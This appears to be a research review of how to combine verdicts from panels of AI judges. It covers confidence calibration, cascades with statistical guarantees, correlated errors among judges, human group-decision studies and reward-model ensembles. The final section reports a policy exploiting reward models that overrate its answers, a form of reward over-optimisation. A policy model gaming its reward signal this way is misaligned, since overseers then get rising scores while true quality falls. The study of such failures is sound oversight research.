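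Tian and colleagues propose a measure, TH-Score, that focuses on the extremes of the confidence range because overseers act on those verdicts. It multiplies the share of verdicts in the extreme bands by e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1. A judge scores well if it is often sure and usually right when sure, and gets a negative score if most of its sure verdicts are wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) can obscure errors among the sure verdicts because it averages over the whole range. Mistral-Nemo has the lowest TH-Score of the 14 judges.

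All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models are much more capable. The trend in the results suggests that these newer models would have smaller calibration errors on JudgeBench, if only because a judge that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most five points on average. This may not hold on harder items, where accuracy is lower. There is little evidence on current frontier judges. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) mentions ConfidenceBench, a 2026 benchmark that applies proper scoring rules to the probabilities frontier models state, but it remains unclear how closely a 90% from one current judge matches a 90% from another.

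### What weighting added to the vote

Tian and colleagues then used several rules to combine the judges' verdicts. They also tested giving the decision to another model, a method they call LLM-as-a-Fuser. The fuser receives the question, both answers, and the judges' reports.

| Rule | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.00% | 10.8 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 80.00% | 10.4 |
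| Votes weighted by the square root of confidence | 80.00% | 10.4 |
| Confidence divided by entropy | 81.71% | 8.5 |
| Best fuser (Qwen3-235B) | 86.29% | 6.4 |
| Worst fuser (GPT-4o) | 49.71% | 44.1 |

A majority vote beat the best single judge by almost three points. Weighting the votes by confidence added no further accuracy because most judges reported similar, high confidence. When every report falls between 85% and 95%, the most confident vote counts only 1.12 times as much as the least confident one. To overturn a majority of eight to six, the six dissenters would need an average confidence a third higher than the majority's, such as 95% against 71%. Taking the square root of the confidence makes the weights even more equal.

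Dividing by entropy increases the differences in weight between high confidence levels. A vote at 95% then counts 2.4 times as much as a vote at 85%, so six judges at 95% can outvote eight at 85%. This rule got 286 pairs right, compared with 280 for the majority vote. That is some evidence that differences between high confidence levels are informative, but a margin of six pairs on one test set could disappear on another. Tian and colleagues also did not test the maximum-confidence rule by itself. They used the highest confidence only to break ties in the majority and confidence-weighted votes.

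The best fuser, Qwen3, gained much more, but it had more information than the confidence scores. It was prompted to note the scores but focus on the quality of the explanations and on whether each judge had followed the evaluation rules. Qwen3 overruled the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them. GPT-4o overruled the majority on 118 pairs and was right on only 6, so it was exactly as accurate as it had been as a single judge.

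An overseer could not have picked a good fuser from each model's accuracy as a single judge. DeepSeek-R1 was among the best single judges at 77%, but reached only 69% as a fuser, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 56% alone and 83% as a fuser. Of the 12 fusers, four beat the majority vote, one equalled it and seven did worse. An overseer using this method therefore still has to decide which model to trust as the fuser, by testing its judgment on pairs with known answers.

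### When confidence fails within one judge

The weaker judges in other experiments resemble Mistral-Nemo. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured whether judges' confidence predicted their agreement with human preferences. The table gives the AUROC for three judges on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers.

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Simulated Annotators |
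|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for predicting whether a judge agreed with people, even for GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest judges. For Mistral-7B, both stated confidence and token probability predicted agreement slightly worse than chance, so the judge was, if anything, more confident when people disagreed with it. The judges were also overconfident, and the weakest judge was the most overconfident. With token probabilities, the expected calibration error was 22 points for GPT-4-turbo and 37 for Mistral-7B.

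Jung and colleagues' own method, Simulated Annotators, imitates the frequent disagreement among people who label the same comparisons. The judge sees a few examples of one annotator's past choices and then evaluates the new pair. It repeats this with examples from up to five annotators, and the overseer averages the resulting probabilities, so the average falls if the verdict changes with the examples. The ECE dropped to 10 points for GPT-4-turbo and 8 for Mistral-7B, which brings the judges much closer to a common scale.

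The human preferences may matter less than the method's name suggests. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo examples with random labels, its AUROC was still 0.71 and its ECE 11 points. Most of that judge's improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, with a small further gain from real human preferences.

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, found another below-chance result in a model that assessed its own answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 12,032 multiple-choice questions 128 times each and divided the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. The model also estimated the probability that its answer was true. Over the resulting 192,512 cases, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.47. The model was right in 32% of the quarter of cases with the highest estimates, compared with 35% of all cases. An overseer who kept only the answers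 the model rated highest would have done worse than one who chose at random.

Sakai and colleagues treat the result as specific to their setup, in which a very small model generated answers with a lot of randomness. The result also concerns self-assessment, where a model may repeat the mistake that produced its answer. A judge of other models' work might not fail in the same way. The failure was in the model's reports about itself, since agreement among its answers was still a useful signal. Agreement within each group of eight answers had an AUROC of 0.70, and the quarter of groups that agreed most were right 59% of the time.

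Confidence also changes with the number of options. In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same questions with two to eight possible answers. With more options, the models assigned lower probabilities to their right answers and higher ones to their wrong answers, and their average accuracy fell from 90% to 67%. A judge's confidence may therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones well when it chooses between two options but not when it chooses among eight.

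### Where following the most confident answer helped

Some methods gain from choosing the most confident option. In *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model choose whether to answer each question directly, take on a role such as an expert, or simulate a discussion among several people and summarise it. The model rated its confidence in each approach, for instance 85%, 70% and 60%, and then answered using the one it rated highest.

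The method was tested on 12 subjective tasks, such as recognising sarcasm and interpreting metaphors. Llama-3-8B averaged 64.1 with this method and 60.9 with the best alternative, which always simulated a discussion. For Qwen-2-7B, the averages were 68.6 and 66.5. The gains were uneven, and on sarcasm Llama-3-8B scored lower with this method (60%) than when it simply reasoned step by step (71%). The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the confidence ratings, because the method also changes the prompt in other ways.

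Sakai and colleagues got a smaller gain from agreement. In their method, each group of eight answers keeps a share of its vote that depends on how much its members agree, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. The method chose the right answer on 42.2% of questions, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote. On the harder questions, it corrected a wrong majority answer 366 times and overturned a right one 185 times. In some of those 185 cases, members of the groups with the wrong answer agreed with each other more strongly than members of the groups with the right one.

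In both cases the overseer compares options from a single model. If that model inflates its confidence by ten points on every option, the ranking stays the same. Different judges inflate by different amounts, so these results lend little support to following the most confident judge on a panel.

### Accepting sure verdicts and passing on the rest

An overseer can still use confidence that is informative only within a judge by accepting that judge's surest verdicts and sending the others to a stronger judge or a person. Each judge needs its own threshold, which need not match the judge's stated probability. For example, a threshold of 90% would let through no mistakes from the invented judge that reported 95% when right and 85% when wrong.

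Jung and colleagues developed a way to set such thresholds with a statistical guarantee. The overseer first chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with human preferences among accepted verdicts, and δ, the acceptable chance of missing that target. The aim is a threshold λ for which

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. To find it, the overseer needs a calibration set, typically 500 comparisons that people have already labelled.

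The procedure starts at a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many verdicts above it disagree with the human labels. The observed disagreement rate could be low by luck, so the procedure calculates the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. If this upper bound is below α, the procedure repeats the test at a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

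Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 verdicts lie above the current threshold. If 12 of them disagree with people, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 16 disagree, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. The test is stricter for small samples, and even with no disagreements, it takes 22 verdicts to bring the bound below 10%.

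The guarantee holds even when a judge's confidence is miscalibrated. If a judge always overstates its confidence by 20 points, the procedure sets a higher threshold. But the overseer can accept many verdicts only if disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. When a judge's most confident verdicts are among its worst, the test fails at high confidence levels and the judge decides few items or none. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* trains a separate estimator to rank the verdicts people would agree with above the others. With this estimator, disagreement fell more consistently as confidence rose, and the procedure met the target more often.

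Jung and colleagues arrange a panel of judges in a cascade, from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B evaluates an item first, and its verdict stands if its confidence exceeds the threshold set for that model. Otherwise the item goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo. If no judge's confidence exceeds its threshold, the cascade gives no verdict. The overseer never compares one judge's confidence with another's.

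The researchers tested the cascade on summaries of online posts with a target of 90% agreement, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The "face value" rows show the results of accepting any verdict with at least 90% confidence, as if the judges were perfectly calibrated.

| Method | Items with a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every item | 100% | 0% |
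| GPT-4-turbo, confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cascade, confidence at face value | 64.6% | 0% |
| Cascade with a fitted threshold for each judge | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The two face-value rows are nearly a direct test of whether confidence is comparable between judges. Applying the same 90% cut-off to all three judges was worse than applying it to GPT-4-turbo alone, because Mistral-7B cleared it so often that it decided 60% of the accepted items. With its own cut-off, Mistral-7B decided 28%, and the cascade met the target at the guaranteed rate.

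The results were similar on conversations between people and chatbots, where the target was 85%. Taking GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value met the target in 0.1% of runs, while the fitted cascade met it in 91%. The cascade gave a verdict on 63% of items and needed GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of those. The guarantee also held when the calibration and test sets contained answers from different chatbots, although it formally requires both sets to come from the same source.

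Human annotators agreed with one another less often on the conversations the cascade left unjudged (82%) than on those it judged (90%). This suggests that the judges' low confidence, as Simulated Annotators measures it, partly reflects real disagreement about which answer is better.

The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With one, the cascade cost about a third less than asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much and raised the share of items with a verdict by only two percentage points. The overseer also has to deal with the items without a verdict, which made up 44% of the summaries. The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group. At a 90% target, up to a tenth of them may still be wrong by human standards, and the errors may concentrate in one kind of item.

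When no human labels are available, an overseer can still rank a panel's decisions by risk, though without a guarantee. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) do this in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* by fitting a statistical model that predicts each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts. A decision gets a higher risk score if the panel is close to evenly split, if individual judges are unsure or differ from the model's prediction, or if changing the order of the answers or the grading instructions tends to change verdicts.

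The majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of items in Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. It was wrong on 19.5% of the half that Ba and colleagues' method rated safest, while the best of four simpler measures reduced the rate only to 22%. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, the error rate fell from 23% overall to 6% in the safest half.

The maximum-confidence rule follows a lone confident judge, whereas this method gives the question a higher score when the other judges' verdicts make that judge's answer unlikely. Part of the score is the cross-entropy between each judge's confidence and the probability implied by the other judges' verdicts. In the medical example, the third judge gives B a probability of 97%. If the other two judges' verdicts imply 40%, the third judge contributes 0.90 to the average, compared with 0.17 if they imply 90%.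 The higher score makes the question more likely to go to a person, who can check the dosage. If all three judges were confident in the same wrong answer, only a verdict that changed with the answer order or the instructions could raise the score.

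## When confident judges share the same error

Psychologists tried the maximum-confidence rule on people before anyone applied it to AI panels. They found that following the more confident person helps only when the people are about equally skilled and most people get the question right.

### Pairs who share their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display that contained it. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured the sensitivity of each person's choices and of the joint decisions, meaning how sharply the choices shifted as the contrast difference grew.

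They compared the results with several formulas. If two people with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ could tell each other exactly what they had seen and how noisy it was, their joint sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²). This is precision weighting, and with it the pair never does worse than its better member. If they can share only their confidence, their joint sensitivity is at most (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The second formula follows if each person's confidence is the perceived contrast difference divided by that person's own noise, and the pair adds the two values, with opposite signs for opposite choices. When the two people disagree, the larger value decides, which is the maximum-confidence rule. Two equally sensitive people gain 41% in sensitivity by working together. But if their sensitivities are 1 and 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is 0.92, so the better member would do better alone. The weaker member's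 confidence mostly reflects noise, yet the pair gives it equal weight. The pair breaks even when the weaker member has √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the other's sensitivity. At a contrast where the better member is right 84% of the time, a partner with that sensitivity is right about 66% of the time.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better together than their better members did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both members' displays on random trials. Pairs still gained when both members had the same noise, but not reliably when only one did. When one member was less than 0.4 times as sensitive as the other, the pair usually did worse than its better member, as the confidence formula predicts.

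Two further experiments tested the effects of talking and feedback separately. Pairs who learned the right answer after every trial but could share only their choices did no better than their more accurate member. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers did better than their more accurate member. In this task, sharing confidence on each item helped pairs in a way that knowing each other's past results did not.

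Ralf Kurvers and colleagues found a similar limit among doctors in 2016. According to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's account of their study, they used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. They combined the diagnoses within groups of doctors, either by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis. A group could beat its best member only if its doctors were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor, whatever its size.

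Confidence does not always predict accuracy, even among similar professionals. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* found that general practitioners were more accurate on written cases when they were more confident, but found no such link when actors played the patients.

AI panels can easily violate the condition of similar skill, as the wide range of accuracies among Tian and colleagues' 14 judges shows.

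### Questions that fool most people

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested pairs whose members never discussed their answers. He had 38 people do the contrast task alone and state their confidence, then paired people of similar accuracy for the analysis. He rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread, so that a habitually confident person could not dominate, and took the more confident member's answer for each item. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better members, and were more accurate than the better member's in 18 of the 19 pairs. Taking the most confident answer among three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

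He then applied the rule to two tasks designed to include many misleading items. People had to say which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "better member" is the person with the higher overall score, who may still do worse on some types of item.

| Items | Better member | Other member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
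|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

On items that most people got wrong, the less confident answer was the better choice. Averaged over both tasks, following the more confident person was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the better member of the pair on items most people got right, but 6.7 points less accurate on items most got wrong. At those rates, following the more confident person is less accurate overall once most people get more than about a third of the items wrong.

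Koriat attributes this to how people become confident. A person samples a few cues from memory or perception, picks the answer that most of them favour, and feels more confident the more the cues agree. If everyone samples from much the same pool of cues, confidence tracks how many other people would give the same answer, and it tracks accuracy only when most cues in that pool favour the correct answer. For example, the more confident of two people is probably right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but probably wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

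Suppose, for example, that each person samples five cues and picks the answer that most of them support, and that each cue has a 30% chance of pointing to the right answer. People whose cues split three to two are the least confident, and 30% of them are right. People whose cues all agree are the most confident, and only 1.4% of them are right. If each cue had a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, the most confident people would feel just as sure, but 98.6% of them would be right.

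*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern among 102 radiologists who read mammograms and 13 physicians who read images of the lower spine. Individual experts were more confident on cases where their colleagues agreed more, although they did not know what their colleagues had said. This held whether the majority was right or wrong, though the majority was wrong on too few of the spine images for that result to be conclusive.

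Discussion may not help when confident judges share the same error. Koriat (2017) notes in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items* that discussion amplifies the error and makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

AI judges could behave the same way if they learned the same misconceptions from overlapping training text. The judge that had absorbed a misconception most thoroughly would then be the most confident. An overseer could not correct for this by rescaling each judge's confidence, because Koriat had already done that and still found the effect.

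### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026 by Guneet Kohli of Apple, measured how many errors AI judges share. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people.

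Suppose n judges have equally large errors, with an average correlation of r between any two. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single judge, whereas independent judges would reduce it to 1/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. This is its effective number of judges. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five of these judges are already worth 1.96 on average, and no number of similar ones could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

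The unanimous verdicts lead to nearly the same number as the formula, even though the formula describes the variance of an average and does not directly predict how often a vote will be right. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on about 99.98%. Two independent judges of average accuracy on this panel (68%) who gave the same answer would be right about 90% of the time, if the three labels were equally common and wrong answers split evenly between the other two. Agreement among all nine was therefore about as informative as agreement between two independent judges.

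Every judge was wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of them and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. Any rule that picks one of the judges' answers fails on all 51, however it uses their confidence. Even a rule that always picked a correct judge when there was one could not exceed 94.9% accuracy.

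Some of these 51 items may have no clear answer, since fewer than half of the people chose the reference answer on 22 of them. But ambiguity does not account for most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation between two judges' errors was only 0.047 higher when they came from the same developer, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

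If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel's accuracy would have been about 94%, 22 points higher than it was. Kohli tried to close this gap by weighting the judges' votes. Weights based on measured accuracy added only 0.2 points. Dawid–Skene, a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Across this test and three others, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap.

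The best single judge nearly matched the panel on the first test and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the others. But an overseer would need some questions with known answers to identify that judge, and Kohli did not test whether it was also the most confident. The judges gave one-word answers on the first test, so the experiment does not show how confident they were in their shared errors. Newer models may also share fewer errors than these nine.

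### The best weights for correlated judges

The formula that weights scores by precision assumes independent errors. If two judges' errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the variance of the pooled score gains a third term:

V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight for the first judge:

w = (s₂² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

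Suppose the two judges' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.6. The first judge's weight is (4 − 1.2)/(1 + 4 − 2.4) ≈ 1.08, so the second judge's is about −0.08. The second weight is negative because the judges tend to err in the same direction and the second errs by more. If the first gives a score of 6 and the second gives 9, the second score suggests that both are too high. The best pooled score is about 5.77, which is lower than either.

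The table shows how the answer changes with the correlation. In the last column, the overseer ignores the correlation and gives the judges weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Correlation | Best weight for the less precise judge | Error with the best weights | Error with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
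| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.74 | 1.17 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best policy is to follow the more precise judge and ignore the other. Correlation can therefore favour the maximum-confidence rule, provided the more confident judge is also the more precise one. Correlation can have the same effect when judges vote. Three judges at 80% outvote one at 90% if their errors are independent, with combined log-odds of 4.16 against 2.20. If the three are effectively copies of one model, they should together get a single weight of 1.39, and the judge at 90% should prevail.

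The overseer needs a good estimate of the correlation to use these weights. If the overseer assumes 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5, the weights of 1.57 and −0.57 produce an error of 1.41, which is much worse than following the first judge alone. Kohli found this kind of instability. Weights based on the measured correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on a test where judges chose the better of two answers, closing 21% of the gap. But on a test of choosing the more plausible explanation, similar weights lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%.

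### Choosing different judges

An overseer can also try to reduce the correlation by changing who is on the panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* shows why adding more judges of the same kind is not enough. In its model, each judge's errors depend partly on a hidden factor that all the judges share. If each judge has accuracy α and the hidden variables behind their errors have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel with the best possible voting rule is

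Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among 12 models answering medical questions, the average ρ was 0.55. At that level, judges that are right 80% of the time would still be wrong together on about 13% of questions, however many the overseer added.

The paper's selection method builds a panel one model at a time, each time adding the model that supplies the most new information about the right answer. With five models, its error rate on the medical questions was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the most accurate models. A simpler method that penalised models for resembling those already chosen added weak models too early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Choosing well slightly reduced errors, but it required questions with known answers.

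### Modelling what the judges have in common

Other methods keep the panel and try to model the shared error. CARE, which Zhao, Shin and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for confounders, which are features such as length that shift several judges' scores without affecting quality. Suppose a long answer deserves a 3, but one judge adds a point for length and another adds two, so they give it 4 and 5. Doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives 3. This calculation works only because the judges have the same bias to different degrees.

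The overseer must also know which pattern in the scores reflects quality and which reflects length. The overseer can detect two common factors from the scores alone, but needs some known answers or a further assumption to tell which is which.

Kohli reports that CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. He did not test it on his panel, but he argues that it faces the same limit as the other weighting methods because the correlations do not follow developers' families. That argument rules out developer family as a simple source of shared error, but not other sources, such as a preference for long answers that is stronger in some judges than in others.

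*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* represents judges' votes with an Ising model, which gives each judge a tendency to vote one way and each pair of judges a coupling that measures how strongly their votes go together. If the couplings are the same for right and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote. Otherwise, the overseer also has to consider which judges agree with each other.

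Suppose two judges check code that is equally likely to be correct or incorrect. Each approves 80% of correct code, independently of the other. Each also approves 30% of incorrect code, but they usually miss the same bugs, so both approve the same 28% of it and each approves another 2% alone.

| Votes | Chance that the code is correct, assuming independent errors | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 88% | 70% |
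| Only the first approves | 43% | 89% |

A split vote between these two judges is better evidence that code is correct than two approvals, because incorrect code rarely splits them. No weighted vote can express this, since a second approval and a second rejection would both have to count against the code. An overseer who assumed the judges were independent would reject code that only one of them approved.

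A model that includes couplings between pairs of judges can recover information that ordinary weights miss, but a panel of nine requires estimating 72 couplings, one for correct items and one for incorrect items in each of 36 pairs. The model also can't help much when all the judges make the same confident mistake, unless similar agreement has often been wrong before.

### Asking judges to predict the other verdicts

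The "surprisingly popular" method asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will choose each answer. It selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows that, under certain assumptions about voters, this method finds the correct answer even when the most popular answer or the most confident answer is wrong.

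*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a case in which the most confident people always give the same answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, 80% of people see evidence in its favour, and if it is false, 70% still do. People who see the evidence vote "true" with 53% confidence, and the others vote "false" with 60% confidence. A majority vote therefore always picks "true", and following the most confident people always picks "false", so each rule is wrong half the time.

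The predictions distinguish the two cases. People who see the evidence expect 75.3% of the group to vote "true", and the others expect 74%, so the average prediction is about 75% either way. If the statement is true, the actual share is 80%, more than predicted. If it is false, the share is 70%, less than predicted, so "false" is the surprisingly popular answer. A real case might be the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people believe it, but those who know the capital is Harrisburg can also predict that others will get it wrong.

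The researchers tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions. MIT News reports the reduction in errors against three other rules:

| Compared with | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 21.3% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 24.2% |
| The answer with the highest average confidence | 22.2% |

The last of these rules resembles the maximum-confidence rule, but averages over everyone who chose an answer instead of following one person. The figures do not show that weighting by confidence was worse than a majority vote. People stated their confidence on only 210 of the 490 questions, so the comparisons with confidence must use a smaller set. Three of the seven studies also included questions about whether a state's largest city was its capital, which tend to produce the kind of error the method can correct.

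McCoy and Prelec built a statistical model on the same idea. On the 210 questions, it made 30% fewer errors than a majority vote and 20% fewer than averaging people's stated probabilities. Averaging therefore made about an eighth fewer errors than the majority vote, so confidence helped somewhat. But once the model had people's predictions, adding their confidence hardly changed its answers. When the researchers removed the predictions instead, the results were almost the same as a majority vote.

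It is less clear that the method would help AI panels. Ai and colleagues prove that, when judges are no worse than chance, the right answer's average lead is no larger under this method than under a majority vote. Their main proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the right answer, although they report an extension without that assumption. They suggest that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so the method has less to correct. Kohli's 51 unanimous failures are evidence against this explanation, at least for the task he studied.

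Ai and colleagues also calculated the predictions instead of asking the models what others would say about a particular question. They used how often the models' answers went together across many questions, after shuffling the answer labels. This method can't show whether a particular question is likely to mislead others, which someone who knows about Harrisburg can report. Their result is therefore weak evidence against asking AI judges for predictions directly.

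In the medical example, suppose the two judges that prefer A expect 90% of judges to choose it. The third has noticed the wrong dosage and expects 80% to choose A because the error is easy to miss. The average prediction is 87%, but only two of the three judges (67%) choose A, so the method selects B. It would also select B if the third judge had misread the question and made the same prediction. The proof that the method finds the right answer assumes an unlimited number of respondents, but on a panel of three, one mistaken vote shifts the vote share by 33 points.

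## Uncertainty in groups of reward models

Developers use reward models' scores to train another model, called the policy, and this training changes the policy's answers. An ensemble of reward models can score the policy's original answers accurately and still be badly wrong about its answers after training.

### Training a policy against an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made five copies of a pretrained language model and gave each a new final layer that outputs a score. They trained all five on the same comparisons. The copies differed only in the new layer's random starting values and the order of the training data.

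They used the ensemble in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the ensemble picks the one with the highest reward, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy repeatedly writes answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-reward ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the old and new probabilities of the policy's answers.

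Both methods can lead to over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Asking people to track true quality throughout training is expensive, so researchers often use a much larger "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train the small reward models, and later grades the policy's answers. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensemble members with at most 1.3 billion. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

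### Trusting one member or lowering the reward

An overseer can use uncertainty to decide which member to believe, or to decide how much reward an answer should get. The names invite confusion. Coste and colleagues call one of their rules "uncertainty-weighted optimization", but it gives every member the same weight and lowers the reward when the members disagree. If member i gives an answer the score Rᵢ and there are k members, their three rules are

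mean: M = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k

worst case: the smallest of R₁, …, Rₖ

variance penalty: M − λV, where V is the average of (Rᵢ − M)²

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Inverse-variance weighting, derived earlier for judges' scores, also needs the standard deviation that each member outputs for its own score. The next table applies all four rules to four invented answers, with λ = 0.25.

| Answer | Three members' scores | Reported standard deviations | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty | Inverse-variance weights |
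|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 6.00 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Q | 8, 7, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 6.67 | 5 | 6.28 | 6.67 |
| R | 10, 9, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 7.00 | 2 | 3.83 | 7.00 |
| S | 9, 3, 3 | 0.5, 2, 2 | 5.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 8.33 |

The mean picks R, the worst case picks P, the variance penalty picks Q, and inverse-variance weighting picks S. Two of the other three rules put S last. If the first member has information about S that the others lack, inverse-variance weighting is the only rule that picks the best answer. But if that member is overconfident, training with this rule teaches the policy to write answers like S.

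These rules also need the members' scores to share a zero point, which ordinary training does not provide. Comparisons only determine the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a member can add any constant to both. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median and minimum are then meaningless. With large offsets, the worst-case rule would mostly follow whichever member tends to give low scores. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

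The offsets can be large. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models identically and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the median variance across the ten models was 4.44 for the preferred answer's score but only 0.01 for the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, so the models agreed almost perfectly on how much better the preferred answer was. On chat prompts, the variance of the difference was 1.38, so offsets did not explain all of the disagreement there.

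### What conservative rewards gained

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles ended about 30% better than the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, while using the lowest score or penalising variance between the scores did not.

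Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when training included the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that a policy trained on the mean exploits any reward model that overrates an answer.

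### Reward models that report a variance

A reward model can also output its own variance, as do the models described earlier that have separate layers for the mean and standard deviation. According to the appendix to *RewardUQ*, this variance captures randomness in the data, which more data would not remove. It does not capture the model's lack of knowledge, which the spread across an ensemble is meant to measure.

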